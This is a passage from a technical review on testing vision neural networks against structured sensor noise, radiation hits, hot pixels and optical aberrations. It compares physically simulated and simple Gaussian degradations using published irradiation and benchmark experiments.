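White noise is independent between pixels and has the same variance s² in each, so S is s² times the identity matrix and the variance of the loss change is s²|g|². The total power, the sum of the diagonal of S, is Ns². Structured noise can put all of this power into a single pattern. The variance of the loss change is then zero if the pattern is at right angles to g, and Ns²|g|², or N times the value for white noise, if it is proportional to g.

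A four-pixel example shows both extremes. Suppose a network compares the left pair with the right pair, so g = (1, 1, −1, −1). With white noise of variance 1, the loss change has a variance of 4. Noise that moves all four pixels up or down together by 1 has the same power, but its effects on the loss cancel. If the noise instead moves the two pairs in opposite directions by 1, the loss rises or falls by 4, which gives a variance of 16, four times that of white noise.

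For a million pixels the upper limit is a factor of a million, but a physical process would match a network's gradient only by chance, whereas an attacker would aim for it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that random noise must be about √N times as large as the smallest label-changing disturbance, where N is the number of colour values. That is roughly 400 times for ImageNet pictures. The square root appears because they measured amplitude instead of power. They also searched for the most harmful pattern within a random 1% of the possible directions. The theory predicts that this pattern must be ten times as large as the smallest disturbance, and the averages for four networks were within 10% of that.

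Tracks are far from the upper limit too. A ten-pixel track does the most harm when the gradient is the same in all ten pixels, so that their contributions add up. If tracks arrive independently and have equal charge in each pixel, this gives at most ten times the variance of white noise with the same power. Independent single-pixel hits don't have even this advantage. Their covariance is the same diagonal matrix as that of white noise, so to first order their average effect is equal. (Particles only add charge, so the formula applies after subtracting the average rise, which is 0.1 electrons per pixel in the example.)

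The closest published analysis suggests that the noise's structure often matters little. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, fixed the total noise power and allowed any covariance. If the gradient has no special relation to the noise, changing a label takes about the same strength of noise as it does with white noise. They tested this on 30,000 ImageNet pictures with the VGG-19 classifier by adding noise only to nearly white pixels. The total power was the same for every picture, but it fell on a few pixels in some and on most pixels in others.

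The results mostly stayed within the predicted range. Pictures with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more noise than predicted, possibly because white pixels often belong to the background. But the range spans a factor of four in amplitude, or 16 in power, so even the tenfold difference that tracks could cause might fit inside it.

### Noise frequency and network sensitivity

Sorting noise by spatial frequency is one way to see that trained networks do not have random gradients. Low frequencies correspond to broad shading and high frequencies to fine grain, and white noise has equal power at all of them. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) treats the frequency content of a network's gradient as a sign of which details the network relies on. By the covariance formula, noise at the frequencies where the gradient is strongest should do the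 most harm.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time, always with the same total strength. An ordinary ImageNet network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The worst patterns cut its accuracy below 30% at a strength of at most 0.07 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is slightly weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, yet the network averaged 45% under that benchmark's Gaussian noise. A weaker disturbance can therefore do more damage than a stronger one if the network is sensitive to its structure.

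Sensitivity also depends on training. Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy on small images from 68% to 92% under shot noise, but lowered it from 90% to 72% under fog and from 82% to 57% under reduced contrast. Fog and reduced contrast are mainly low-frequency changes. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes the same trade-off in earlier work. A developer who trains and tests on Gaussian noise could therefore make a network worse on low-frequency disturbances without noticing.

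The effect of noise also depends on the task. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that a classifier of small photographs was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while a classifier of house numbers was sensitive to low frequencies but not high ones.

People are poor judges of which noise will make a network fail. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested how well 14 people and 76 networks identified objects in low-contrast grey pictures with Gaussian noise confined to one frequency band at a time. People were sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide, or one doubling of frequency, while the networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide. A tester may therefore dismiss noise that looks harmless but makes the network fail. But a network that responds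 to a wide range of frequencies is unaffected by fewer kinds of noise, so the exact frequency of a disturbance matters less.

Ten-pixel tracks have up to ten times the power of equal-energy white noise in patterns much broader than a track, and less than white noise in some fine patterns. Gaussian noise with the same distribution of power over frequencies would look like faint, blotchy grain and contain no tracks. Yin and colleagues found a similar problem with fog when they trained a network on random noise with the same average power at each frequency as the benchmark's fog. The network's accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74% to 46%. This was a training experiment and not a test of matched noise, but it shows that two disturbances can have the same frequency content and still differ in ways that affect a network's performance.

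### Rare large errors

Two disturbances with the same covariance can differ in how often they cause a large error. Suppose a network's decision depends on 100 pixels. Each extra electron in any of them lowers the correct answer's score by one point, and the network makes a mistake if the score falls by more than 300. With Gaussian noise of 6.3 electrons per pixel, the score has a standard deviation of 63, so it falls by more than 300 about once in a million frames.

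If the noise instead consists of single-pixel hits of 400 electrons, again at 250 per million pixels, the variance of the score is the same. But 2.5% of frames have a hit among the 100 pixels, and one hit is enough to cause a mistake. The Gaussian test would miss almost all of these mistakes.

The result reverses if the network has a smaller safety margin. If a fall of 100 is enough to cause a mistake, Gaussian noise causes mistakes in 5.7% of frames, and the hits still cause them in 2.5%. An ad hoc test can therefore overstate the danger to a network with a small margin and understate it for one with a large margin. The difference between the two kinds of noise shrinks when many hits affect the decision and each contributes little, because their sum then approaches a normal distribution.

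The experiment by Franceschi and colleagues provides little evidence about such rare failures. They measured the amount of noise needed to change the label in 15% of trials. Their noise was concentrated in space, but it did not consist of occasional large perturbations, because every nearly white pixel received noise in every trial.

The first-order formula also assumes that the loss changes in proportion to the disturbance. A 400-electron spike on a black background is a large change, and many networks contain steps that keep only the highest of several neighbouring values, so a spike can displace the real signal. The second-order term has the same average for both kinds of noise, because that average also depends only on the covariance. The averages first differ in terms with higher powers of the disturbance. In the example, the average fourth power is 6.4 million for the hits and 4,800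 for Gaussian noise.

Nonlinearity can also reduce the damage, for example when a pixel saturates or a denoiser deletes an isolated hit. A linear calculation would overestimate the harm in both cases.

### Errors that persist across frames

Many vision systems combine several frames to suppress noise. If the noise in one pixel has variance s² and a correlation of ρ between any two frames, the average of K frames has variance

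$$\frac{s^2}{K}\,[1 + (K-1)\rho]$$

Independent noise has ρ = 0, so averaging 100 frames cuts it to a tenth. A track that appears in only one frame drops from 400 electrons to 4, and a median would remove it. A hot pixel's error is fully correlated (ρ = 1), so averaging leaves it unchanged.

Persistence also defeats safeguards that act on a network's decisions. Suppose a detector triggers a false alarm only if it makes the same mistake in three consecutive frames. If mistakes occur independently in 2.5% of frames, this happens in about one in 64,000 sets of three frames. If hot pixels cause the mistakes, the same 2.5% average could mean that the detector misreads an object at only one position in 40, but does so in every frame while the object stays there, so the three-frame rule gives no protection.

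Camera movement can help, because the scene shifts across the sensor while the hot pixel stays in place. But software that estimates motion by tracking bright points may treat the hot pixel as evidence that the camera is still.

Subtracting a map of known hot pixels helps, but it doesn't correct for dark-current shot noise, blinking pixels or newer damage. A test that draws new noise for every picture can't reveal these problems, even if each picture is physically accurate. The tester needs a video with the same damage map in every frame.

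### When physical detail should matter

According to the theory, physical simulation matters most when the scene is dark, the target is only a few pixels wide, or one bright spot can trigger a decision. A star tracker meets all three conditions. Physical simulation also matters when persistent damage affects a system that relies on several frames, or when noise with stripes or broad patches affects a network that is sensitive to low frequencies.

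Gaussian noise of the right strength should be an adequate substitute for a real disturbance made up of many small, independent errors, such as shot and read noise in a well-lit picture. In daylight, the choice between simulated particle tracks and Gaussian noise may hardly matter because the scene hides both.

Before running a large simulation, a tester can calculate a network's gradient on a few hundred pictures and multiply it by examples of both disturbances. This gives the spread of the predicted changes and the size of the rare large ones. Running the network on the same disturbed pictures then shows whether the linear prediction holds. If the two disturbances produce similar spreads and extremes, there is little reason to expect the extra physics to reveal new failures in single frames.

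Even when structure matters, the tester may not need a full particle-transport simulation. The radiation calculations used only the hit rate, charge per pixel, track length and track persistence. If a similar camera has already flown or been irradiated, the tester can measure all four from its dark frames. Simulation is most useful when no such frames exist, for instance because the shielding or orbit is new.

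## Experiments with irradiated cameras and simulated radiation faults

Theory suggests that radiation should cause the most trouble when its hits are rare and bright and the scene is dark. Testing this requires a camera in a radiation beam, or at least a noise model based on an irradiated camera. Several groups have run such experiments, but they mostly measured how much harm radiation does, without checking whether simpler noise would cause the same harm.

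### A robot's camera under gamma rays

At Sellafield, the largest nuclear site in Europe, a robot called CARMA has monitored radiation with the help of a cheap commercial camera module, the Raspberry Pi camera. In *Gamma-Induced Image Degradation Analysis of Robot Vision Sensor for Autonomous Inspection* (2021), Khanam, Aslam and colleagues exposed cameras of this type to gamma rays from a cobalt-60 source. The Raspberry Pi camera had degraded least in their earlier test of three commercial cameras.

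They give dose rates in grays per minute, where one gray is 0.1 krad. Field reports from the damaged Fukushima plant list rates up to 0.0011 Gy/min, but a 2017 measurement inside a contaminated reactor vessel there was close to 9 Gy/min.

For the first experiment, Khanam and colleagues covered the lenses with black tape. They irradiated five new cameras, each at a different rate between 0.55 and 4 Gy/min, and took pictures once each camera had absorbed 100 Gy. Without radiation, no pixel exceeded half the maximum value. In a 1.3-second exposure, 8% of pixels exceeded that level at 0.55 Gy/min, 26% at 1.34 Gy/min and 47% at 3 Gy/min.

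They then checked whether this brightness came from the radiation passing through at that moment or from accumulated damage. One camera received 50 Gy in each of five periods, at dose rates of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2 Gy/min. The signal rose and fell with the dose rate and was only slightly stronger when a rate was repeated. Most of the disturbance was therefore temporary, so accurately modelling particle hits matters more for simulating these images than accurately modelling lasting damage.

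The percentages also suggest what kind of noise this was. If each pixel's brightness were the sum of many small contributions, hardly any pixels should pass the halfway mark at the lowest rate. Suppose instead that one large hit is enough, and that hits arrive independently at a rate proportional to the dose rate R. The share of bright pixels is then

$$f = 1 - e^{-kR}$$

Fitting k to the measurement at 3 Gy/min gives 0.21. The formula then predicts 25% at 1.34 Gy/min and 11% at 0.55 Gy/min, close to the measured 26% and 8%. So the noise probably consisted largely of isolated strong hits, even at these high dose rates. Khanam and colleagues fitted a straight line, which implies that every pixel would pass the halfway mark at 6.25 Gy/min. If hits are independent, about a quarter of the pixels would still be below that mark at this dose rate.

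### Surveillance and visual odometry

In the second experiment, Khanam and colleagues removed the tape and photographed a 12-by-12 chessboard at 0.73, 1.46 and 2.92 Gy/min. They again used a new camera for each rate and compared its pictures with one it had taken before irradiation. The peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 17.1 dB at the lowest rate to 14.4 dB at the highest. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.58 to 0.19.

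Khanam and colleagues were interested in visual odometry, in which a robot estimates its own motion by matching distinctive points from one image to the next. They used the Harris detector, a standard corner-finding method, and counted how many corners still matched after irradiation. Between 97.4% and 99.6% of the matches disappeared, because the detector picked out bright specks instead of the corners of the chessboard. They concluded that the images were unreliable for odometry but still usable for surveillance.

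Khanam and colleagues tested neither conclusion on the task itself. The odometry threshold comes from work by Ali, Anjum and Hussain on deliberately altered images, in which a robot that had lost 92.37% of its Harris matches could no longer recognise places it had visited. The baseline Khanam and colleagues used was the number of matches between a picture and itself. Even two clean photographs taken one after the other would have fewer matches, and they do not report how many fewer. The surveillance threshold comes from an earlier irradiation study, which found pictures useful down to 4.7 dB and a structural similarity of 0.2. At the highest dose rate, the similarity was slightly below even this lenient limit.

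The experiment also doesn't show the rate at which odometry begins to fail, since almost all matches were already lost at the lowest rate tested. That rate was more than 600 times the rate in the Fukushima field reports.

The exposure time also makes the result harder to apply. A 1.3-second exposure collects 43 times as many hits as a 0.03-second video frame. If the camera used the same gain, the formula above gives a video frame at 2.92 Gy/min about 1.4% bright pixels instead of 46%. At the Fukushima field rate, the frame would have about five bright pixels in a million. A robot in a dark building may need long exposures, but one with good lamps could probably keep navigating at dose rates that ruined these photographs.

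### The control that the gamma experiment lacks

Khanam and colleagues describe the radiation noise as salt-and-pepper noise, which any image library can produce. They could have added such noise to the clean chessboard until it also reached 14.4 dB, then counted the matches again. On the COCO photographs that Becker and colleagues measured, benchmark impulse noise passes this level between severities 3 and 4. The Harris detector responds strongly to isolated dots, so impulse noise this strong would probably have destroyed most of the matches too. If so, a simple test would have revealed the same failure without the gamma source.

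Radiation raises the average brightness as well as adding random specks, so a fair comparison has to match the strength of each effect separately. If every pixel got brighter by 16% of the full scale, for example, the peak signal-to-noise ratio would drop to about 16 dB, but the corners would stay where they were.

Dark frames aren't a reliable guide to the error in a lit picture either. A dark frame with 47% of its pixels above half the maximum value has a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 10 dB or worse compared with a clean one. The chessboard pictures had a better ratio at nearly the same dose rate. The white squares may explain part of the difference, since pixels already near their maximum can't get much brighter. Camera settings may explain the rest.

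### Degradation models from measured sensors

Researchers can also build a noise model directly from irradiation data, without a particle simulation. NCNR's *D5.1*, a summary from Britain's National Centre for Nuclear Robotics, describes such models from a University of Essex team, which measured how neutrons and gamma rays affect off-the-shelf cameras, whole robots, communications and computers. Developers can feed the resulting noise and degradation models to perception software. The team also trained machine-learning models to predict how long a sensor, robot or processor will last, and identified the point at which a system fails.

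This approach needs no knowledge of a chip's internal layers, which manufacturers rarely publish. But the summary gives no figures on how closely the models reproduce real images, so it doesn't show that they are accurate.

For space cameras, a laboratory may deliver in hours a radiation dose that takes years to build up in orbit. Some of the damage heals over weeks, so a quick irradiation can leave a sensor with more hot pixels than the same dose would in flight. Measurements in orbit can show how large the difference is. In *Radiation-induced Degradation and On-orbit Performance Assessment of an sCMOS Detector*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the radiation damage and in-orbit performance of a scientific CMOS detector, a low-noise type of sensor. They modelled the camera's structure and radiation shielding, including a titanium-window version of the cryostat, the chamber that keeps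 the detector cold. Such studies can help set the dark current and hot pixels in a simulator, but they cover only the detector and not the software that interprets its images.

### An event camera in a neutron beam

The most complete path from irradiation to a software test involves an event camera, which produces a stream of events instead of frames. Each pixel independently reports an ON event when its brightness rises by a certain proportion and an OFF event when it falls, and each event is timed to the microsecond.

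Roffe, Akolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Neutron-Induced, Single-Event Effects on Neuromorphic Event-based Vision Sensor*, placed a 640 by 480 pixel camera in a neutron beam at Los Alamos for two days. The neutrons had energies from 0.1 to more than 600 MeV, and less than an hour in the beam equals many years of exposure to the neutrons that cosmic rays produce. The lens cap stayed on for most recordings, so every event in them came from the radiation or from the sensor's slight noise.

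When the camera faced the beam, one corner of the sensor produced about twice as many noise events as the opposite corner, which Roffe and colleagues attribute to poor alignment. When the camera was turned by 90 degrees, the events were spread evenly across the sensor. The total number of events did not differ significantly between the two positions.

Some hits produced small clusters and others produced straight lines, where a particle had presumably travelled along the sensor. When the camera faced the beam, it recorded about twice as many clusters as it did at 90 degrees, and the lines were at most 30 to 50 pixels long. At 90 degrees, it recorded five to seven times as many lines, some of them 300 pixels long.

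Each hit also followed a characteristic pattern over time. One line of 190 pixels produced 2,031 ON events in about 0.8 milliseconds (roughly 11 per pixel), then 1,090 OFF events over about 20 milliseconds (roughly 6 per pixel). Roffe and colleagues suggest that the particle causes a surge of current in the photodiodes, which the pixels register as a sudden brightening, then as a slow darkening as the current returns to normal. They found no permanent damage.

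The noise also depended on background light. Radiation produced nearly 1.5 times as many ON events with the lens cap on as in a room lit at about 500 lux. An event camera responds to relative changes in current, so the same radiation-induced surge is a smaller change when light is already driving a current through the photodiode. A test that injects the same noise into bright and dark scenes misses this difference.

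To see whether the camera remained useful, Roffe and colleagues filmed a swinging pendulum with and without the beam. The pendulum produced about 3.4 events for every one from radiation, and its frequency was still easy to identify. They also calculated optical flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point. Because the directions with and without radiation had a correlation of 0.72, they concluded that radiation did not affect the calculation.

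This conclusion is too strong. With a correlation of 0.72, one recording accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Two swings of a pendulum are never identical, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with radiation. A correlation between two recordings made without the beam would have shown how much, but Roffe and colleagues don't report one.

### Building an injector from the measurements

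Beam time is expensive, so Roffe and colleagues turned their measurements into a program called Event-RINSE, which adds radiation noise to any event recording. It works as follows:

1. At each step in time, the program decides at random whether a hit occurs, at a rate the user sets.
2. It picks a starting pixel, with every pixel equally likely.
3. It chooses between a cluster and a line according to the angle θ between the beam and the direction the sensor faces:

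$$P(\text{cluster}) = |\cos(\theta + \varepsilon)|, \qquad P(\text{line}) = 1 - P(\text{cluster})$$

where ε is a small random error.

4. It selects the other pixels of the cluster or line.
5. In each of these pixels it generates a burst of ON events lasting about 2 milliseconds, a pause of about 0.1 milliseconds, and then OFF events that become rarer over about 8 milliseconds.

The model's time profile differed from the measured average by 5% for ON events and 12.3% for OFF events. Roffe and colleagues had based the model on the same measurements, so these small differences show a good fit but don't show that the program would predict a new camera's noise.

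Roffe and colleagues didn't need a particle simulation to decide where the hits should land, because the measurements justified the simplest possible rule. But a program that added independent noise to every pixel would have missed the clusters, the lines and the sequence of ON and OFF events. Nobody tested whether those details matter to software, so the experiment supports a simple rule only for the position of hits and doesn't settle whether the other details need physical simulation.

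Event-RINSE also simplifies more than the measurements justify. At 90 degrees, its formula produces almost no clusters, but the real camera still recorded about half as many as when it faced the beam. The program also has no setting for background light. The accelerator may have influenced the timing of the ON bursts, because its neutrons arrived in 0.6-millisecond pulses about 8 milliseconds apart, and the bursts followed those pulses. Particles in space don't arrive this way, so the bursts they cause may last for a different length of time.

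### A recognition network with injected noise

In 2023, Roffe, Akolkar and colleagues, in *Radiation-Induced Noise Resilience of Neuromorphic Architectures*, used Event-RINSE to test a network that recognises handwritten digits. The digits came from N-MNIST, a standard set of event-camera recordings. The network uses a method called HOTS, short for hierarchy of time surfaces. For each event at time t, it looks at the surrounding pixels and gives each one the value

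$$e^{-(t - t_{\text{last}})/\tau}$$

where t_last is the time of that pixel's latest event of the same type and τ sets how quickly old events fade. With τ at 20 milliseconds, for example, a neighbour that was active 10 milliseconds ago gets 0.61 and one that was active 100 milliseconds ago gets less than 0.01. The resulting pattern, the time surface, shows how an edge has just moved past the pixel. Three layers of such patterns, covering areas from 7 to 25 pixels wide, feed a small classifier.

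Accuracy fell with as few as five noise occurrences per second. At about 80 per second it was 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. It fell less than average for the digit 5 and more for the digit 1, probably because a plain stroke has fewer features for the network to use. Roffe and colleagues also irradiated the computer boards that ran the network, where particles corrupt data in the processor instead of the image. They found errors in the time surfaces but no loss of accuracy.

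Five occurrences per second add a lot of noise, because each consists of several hundred events. N-MNIST recordings are 34 pixels wide, so the same density of hits over the full sensor used in the Los Alamos beam would be about 1,300 per second. Roffe and colleagues consider such high rates unlikely outside extreme environments. They also limited how many events the network used, to suit small onboard computers. In the beam test it used only the first 100 events of each digit, so a single hit could supply more events than the digit itself. They expect that a network allowed more events would tolerate more noise.

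There was no comparison with simple noise here either. For an event camera, simple noise of matched strength could consist of the same number of false ON and OFF events, scattered independently over the picture and the recording time. The two kinds of noise might well have different effects, because a common filter for event cameras deletes any event whose neighbours have recently been inactive. It would remove most scattered events but keep clusters and lines, whose pixels fire together. A developer who tested such a system only with scattered noise could therefore wrongly conclude that the filter had solved the problem. Physical simulation is supposed to find failures of this kind, but this one is so far only a prediction.

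### Simulated faults for a comet lander

Engineers planning a new mission may not have an irradiated camera to study. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* deals with a planned spacecraft that would make repeated hops across a comet, guided partly by its camera. The mission hadn't chosen a camera model, so the researchers collected faults from earlier missions and from engineers' experience. They simulated six of these faults in 5,000 pictures of the comet 67P/Churyumov-Gerasimenko.

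The table separates the parts that rest on physics, measurements or the design of cameras from those that the researchers set by hand.

| Fault | Physical or measured basis | Set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Vignetting (dark edges) | Cosine-fourth law for light arriving at an angle | Brightness at the centre |
| Broken pixels | Demosaicing spreads the error, and trailing lines follow the readout direction | 10 to 150 per picture, with random brightness |
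| Broken lines | Readout faults affect whole rows or columns | 1 to 5 per picture, black or white |
| Stray light | Flares lie on a line through the Sun and the picture's centre | Ready-made textures, with random size and brightness |
| Dust on the lens | Visual resemblance to a picture from the Hayabusa2 mission | 30 to 100 grains, drawn as Gaussian spots |
| Ageing optics | None specific to a lens | Gaussian blur of varying width |

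Vignetting has the best physical basis. It follows the cosine-fourth law, which multiplies the brightness of light arriving at an angle θ from the lens axis by cos⁴ θ. The simulated camera has a 65-degree field of view, so light reaches the edge of the picture at 32.5 degrees and the edge is about half as bright as the middle. The simulation of stray light is closer to imitation because it uses textures. The researchers knew of methods that trace light through a lens but preferred textures because they wanted to cover many possible lenses.

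The simulation of broken pixels is partly physically grounded and partly ad hoc. The paper includes measurements in which a hot pixel's brightness rises with the sensitivity setting and in proportion to the exposure time, but in the simulation the brightness is random. A tester therefore can't use the simulated images to find the exposure time or the year of the mission at which navigation would begin to fail.

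The simulation may also leave out clusters of broken pixels, the most harmful arrangement. The paper cites experience from the OSIRIS-REx asteroid mission, where more than three broken pixels close together could cause software to misdetect objects on the surface. It also cites evidence from commercial cameras that broken pixels occur side by side more often than chance would predict. If the simulator scatters 150 defects uniformly at random over a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, only about one picture in 12 will contain two that touch, and groups of four will be extremely rare. A tester could place such groups deliberately without simulating particles.

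The dataset's pictures are independent of one another and don't follow a flight path. The same defect therefore doesn't reappear in successive frames, and the dataset can't test a navigation program that relies on several successive frames. It also lacks short-lived particle tracks.

These choices suit the dataset's purpose better than they suit a robustness test. The researchers want to train networks to recognise faults and mark the affected pixels, which requires many clear examples of every fault, however rare it is in flight. Every picture comes with masks that show where each fault is, but the researchers leave training a segmentation network on them to future work. So there are no results yet on which faults a network can detect, or on whether the physically based ones are harder to find than the imitations.

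A mission can also stop relying on its camera when faults are likely, instead of tolerating them. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* notes that the Mars helicopter Ingenuity used only its motion sensors during take-off and landing, when dust would have spoiled its pictures. Khanam and colleagues propose that nuclear robots could similarly stop relying on their cameras above a certain radiation reading.

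### The missing radiation comparison

No published experiment appears to run the same vision model on radiation from a transport simulation and on random noise of matched strength, though one could exist, since the literature is divided between nuclear engineering, astronomy and robotics. Two studies come close. Cui and colleagues ran the same networks on sensor damage and on sensor noise, but they drew the damage by hand and did not match the strengths. Li and colleagues fed simulated radiation tracks to a network, but its task was to classify the tracks, so the radiation was what it had to recognize rather than a disturbance.

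The claim that physical simulation finds failures that simple noise misses is therefore untested for radiation. The experiments show that radiation can ruin feature matching and digit recognition, but they don't establish whether testing with Gaussian noise is adequate.

The comparison itself would be fairly cheap for a laboratory that already has irradiated dark frames. The experimenter would add each frame's radiation charge to a clean RAW image before applying the saturation limit, and then run the vision model on three versions of the picture:

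- The first keeps the radiation charge as the camera recorded it.
- The second contains exactly the same values, moved to random pixels.
- The third contains Gaussian noise with the same mean and the same mean squared error.

If the recorded version causes more mistakes than the shuffled one, the shape of the tracks matters. If the shuffled version causes more mistakes than the Gaussian one, the few very large errors in the noise matter, and a simple formula that places bright pixels at the right rate might be enough. Repeating the test with simulated frames in place of the recorded ones would show whether the transport simulation causes the same mistakes as real radiation.

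About 1,000 labelled pictures might be enough. If two versions lead to different outcomes on 10% of the pictures, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of one percentage point, so a gap of two or three points would be detectable. The experimenter would need to repeat the test with dark and bright scenes and with short and long exposures, because all the evidence so far suggests that the answer depends on both scene brightness and exposure time.

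## Controlled comparisons of physical and simple degradation

Researchers in low-light imaging, optics and computer graphics have run the kind of comparison missing for radiation. None of these comparisons meets every condition of a fair test, so this section describes the conditions before the results.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A controlled comparison applies physical and simple degradation to the same images and runs the same trained model on both sets. Otherwise, a difference in score might come from the images or the training. Ideally, the model has not trained on either degradation, because training on one would give it an advantage in that half of the test.

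The two degradations also need equal strength on a stated measure, preferably with a check on a second measure. The comparison needs more than one severity, because the kind of noise that does more harm can reverse as severity rises. In the earlier example of rare errors, which kind did more harm depended on the network's safety margin, and stronger noise reduces that margin.

Tests with random noise need repeated draws and many pictures. A single map of bad pixels might miss most of the objects, and testing ten maps would show how much the result depends on chance. With 64 pictures, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points.

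Average scores can hide failures that the simple degradation misses. If the simple and physical degradations each lower accuracy from 90% to 80%, but on different pictures, the averages match even though one picture in ten fails only under the physical degradation. The tester should therefore count the pictures that the model gets right under the simple degradation and wrong under the physical one.

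Real degraded images are the best way to tell which of two simulated tests is right when they disagree. Testing on them also guards against a faulty simulator that produces failures no camera would cause.

### Dark counts in a single-photon camera

The strongest evidence comes from a camera whose pixels, called single-photon avalanche diodes, detect photons one at a time. A pixel sometimes registers a count when no photon has arrived. These false counts, called dark counts, correspond to dark current in an ordinary sensor. A detection in one pixel can also trigger a false count in a neighbouring pixel, an effect called crosstalk.

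Mergaert, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging*, simulate both effects. In each 1-millisecond frame, pixel i records

$$C_i \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(s_i + d_i)$$

counts, where s_i is the average number from light and d_i the average number of dark counts. Each count then has a 2% chance of adding one more in an adjacent pixel. The dark-count rate differs between pixels and stays fixed throughout a simulated sequence. Mergaert and colleagues took the spread of rates from dark measurements of the real sensor and masked its worst pixels in both real and simulated images.

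A small network was trained to recognise handwritten digits, using 59,936 simulated examples at each light level. It was then tested on 64 other digits, printed and recorded with the real camera. The darkest setting was 0.15 lux, about as dark as a moonlit night. To find out which parts of the noise model mattered, the training was repeated with simplified noise but the same scenes, network design and training settings. The table shows how many of the 64 real digits each network recognised.

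| Noise in the training images | 1.85 lux | 0.40 lux | 0.15 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Same dark-count rate in every pixel | 60 | 61 | 47 |
| No crosstalk | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| No dark counts | 55 | 40 | 21 |
| Shot noise only | 55 | 44 | 24 |

The second row is the most useful for comparing physical and simple noise. In it, every active pixel has the average rate of 959 dark counts per second, which changes how the counts are distributed over the pixels but not their expected total. At 0.15 lux, this change lowered accuracy on real digits from 93.75% to 73.44%.

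The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of digits. Even if the simplified network recognised two digits that the full one missed, the split would be 15 to 2 in the full network's favour. If the networks were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 400 trials. This calculation doesn't account for luck in training, and Mergaert and colleagues report only one run per network.

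Removing crosstalk lowered accuracy by at most four digits, or 6.25 percentage points. This loss could be chance, since if two equally good networks disagreed on four digits, one or the other would get all four right one time in eight. A large effect would be surprising, because crosstalk adds only about one count for every 50.

The result for dark counts is strong evidence that the structure of noise matters, because the comparison used real recordings for testing and changed only one property of the noise. The effect also appeared at the darkest setting, as theory predicts. Each pixel averages almost one dark count per frame at any light level, so dark counts matter more as the signal gets weaker. At the two brighter settings, the uniform rate reduced the number of correctly classified digits by only one or two.

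The scaling of the images probably adds to the effect. Each frame is divided by its own highest count before it enters the network. If the strokes of a digit have four counts per pixel, they appear at full brightness when no other pixel has more, but a single noisy pixel with ten counts reduces them to 40%.

The two versions had equal average dark counts but not equal mean squared error. As an invented example, if one pixel in 20 averages five dark counts per frame and the others average 0.75, the overall average is still 0.96, but the variance across the picture is nearly twice that of a uniform rate. Some of the 20-point loss may come from a difference in noise strength that the average doesn't capture. A tester could check this by raising the uniform rate until the squared errors matched.

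### Evidence from training and evidence from testing

Mergaert and colleagues changed the noise in the training images, while a robustness tester changes the noise in the test images. Their results on simulated digits are still slightly relevant to robustness testing. At 0.15 lux, each of the five networks in the table recognised 61 of 64 simulated digits when the noise was the same kind as in its training. A developer with only those scores would have considered the networks equally good, although their results on real digits ranged from 21 to 60. The network trained on uniform dark counts did well on simulated digits with uniform dark counts but failed on real ones.

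However, every network had been trained on the kind of noise used in its own test, so high scores were to be expected. Testers more often receive a network trained on something else, such as ordinary photographs, and want to know which kind of noise best predicts how well it will work in the field. Such a network might perform equally badly with both patterns of dark counts. The simple test would then be adequate, even though training on simple noise is not.

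Mergaert and colleagues did not run each network on the simulated digits made for the others. They already have the networks and the images, so they could do this without new recordings. If the network trained on uniform dark counts scored about 47 on digits from the full model, the physical test would have predicted the failure that the simple test missed. If it scored 61 again, the physical test would not have predicted the failure either.

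### Lens aberrations and disk-shaped blur

The defocus blur in ImageNet-C spreads every point of the picture into an even disk, identical in all three colours. Real lenses spread points into other shapes. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) introduced the OpticsBench benchmark to test whether the shape matters.

They calculated the blur of a single point from the distortion of the light wave as it leaves the lens:

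$$h = \left|\mathcal{F}\{P\,e^{-2\pi i A Z}\}\right|^2$$

Here P is 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside it. Z is a Zernike polynomial, a standard shape for the distortion, and A is its size in wavelengths. The Fourier transform, written as a script F, converts the wave at the lens into a pattern at the sensor. The pattern depends on Z. Coma leaves a lopsided smear like a comet's tail, and astigmatism blurs some directions more than others. Müller and colleagues repeated the calculation for red, green and blue, which produces coloured fringes around edges.

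To match each pattern to the disk, they started with a guess for A, adjusted it in steps of 0.1 and kept the best overall fit. They judged the fit by comparing the sharpness of the two blurs, including the level of detail at which half the contrast survives, and by comparing blurred test charts using structural similarity and peak signal-to-noise ratio. They matched eight distortions, grouped into four pairs, at five severities each, which produced a million test images from 50,000 ImageNet images.

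Müller and colleagues trained five networks on 100 ImageNet classes without blur. In the supplementary results, these networks averaged 78.7% accuracy on clean pictures.

| Blur | Severity 1 (%) | Severity 3 (%) | Severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk from ImageNet-C | 54.4 | 31.1 | 14.9 |
| Astigmatism | 49.3 | 27.6 | 13.1 |
| Coma | 53.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
| Defocus and spherical aberration | 49.8 | 28.1 | 13.9 |
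| Trefoil (three-cornered blur) | 56.3 | 30.8 | 21.4 |

The disk slightly understates the harm from astigmatism and clearly overstates the harm from coma and trefoil at severity 5. Imperfect matching may partly explain the difference at severity 5, since no single value of A can match a lopsided smear to a disk on every measure.

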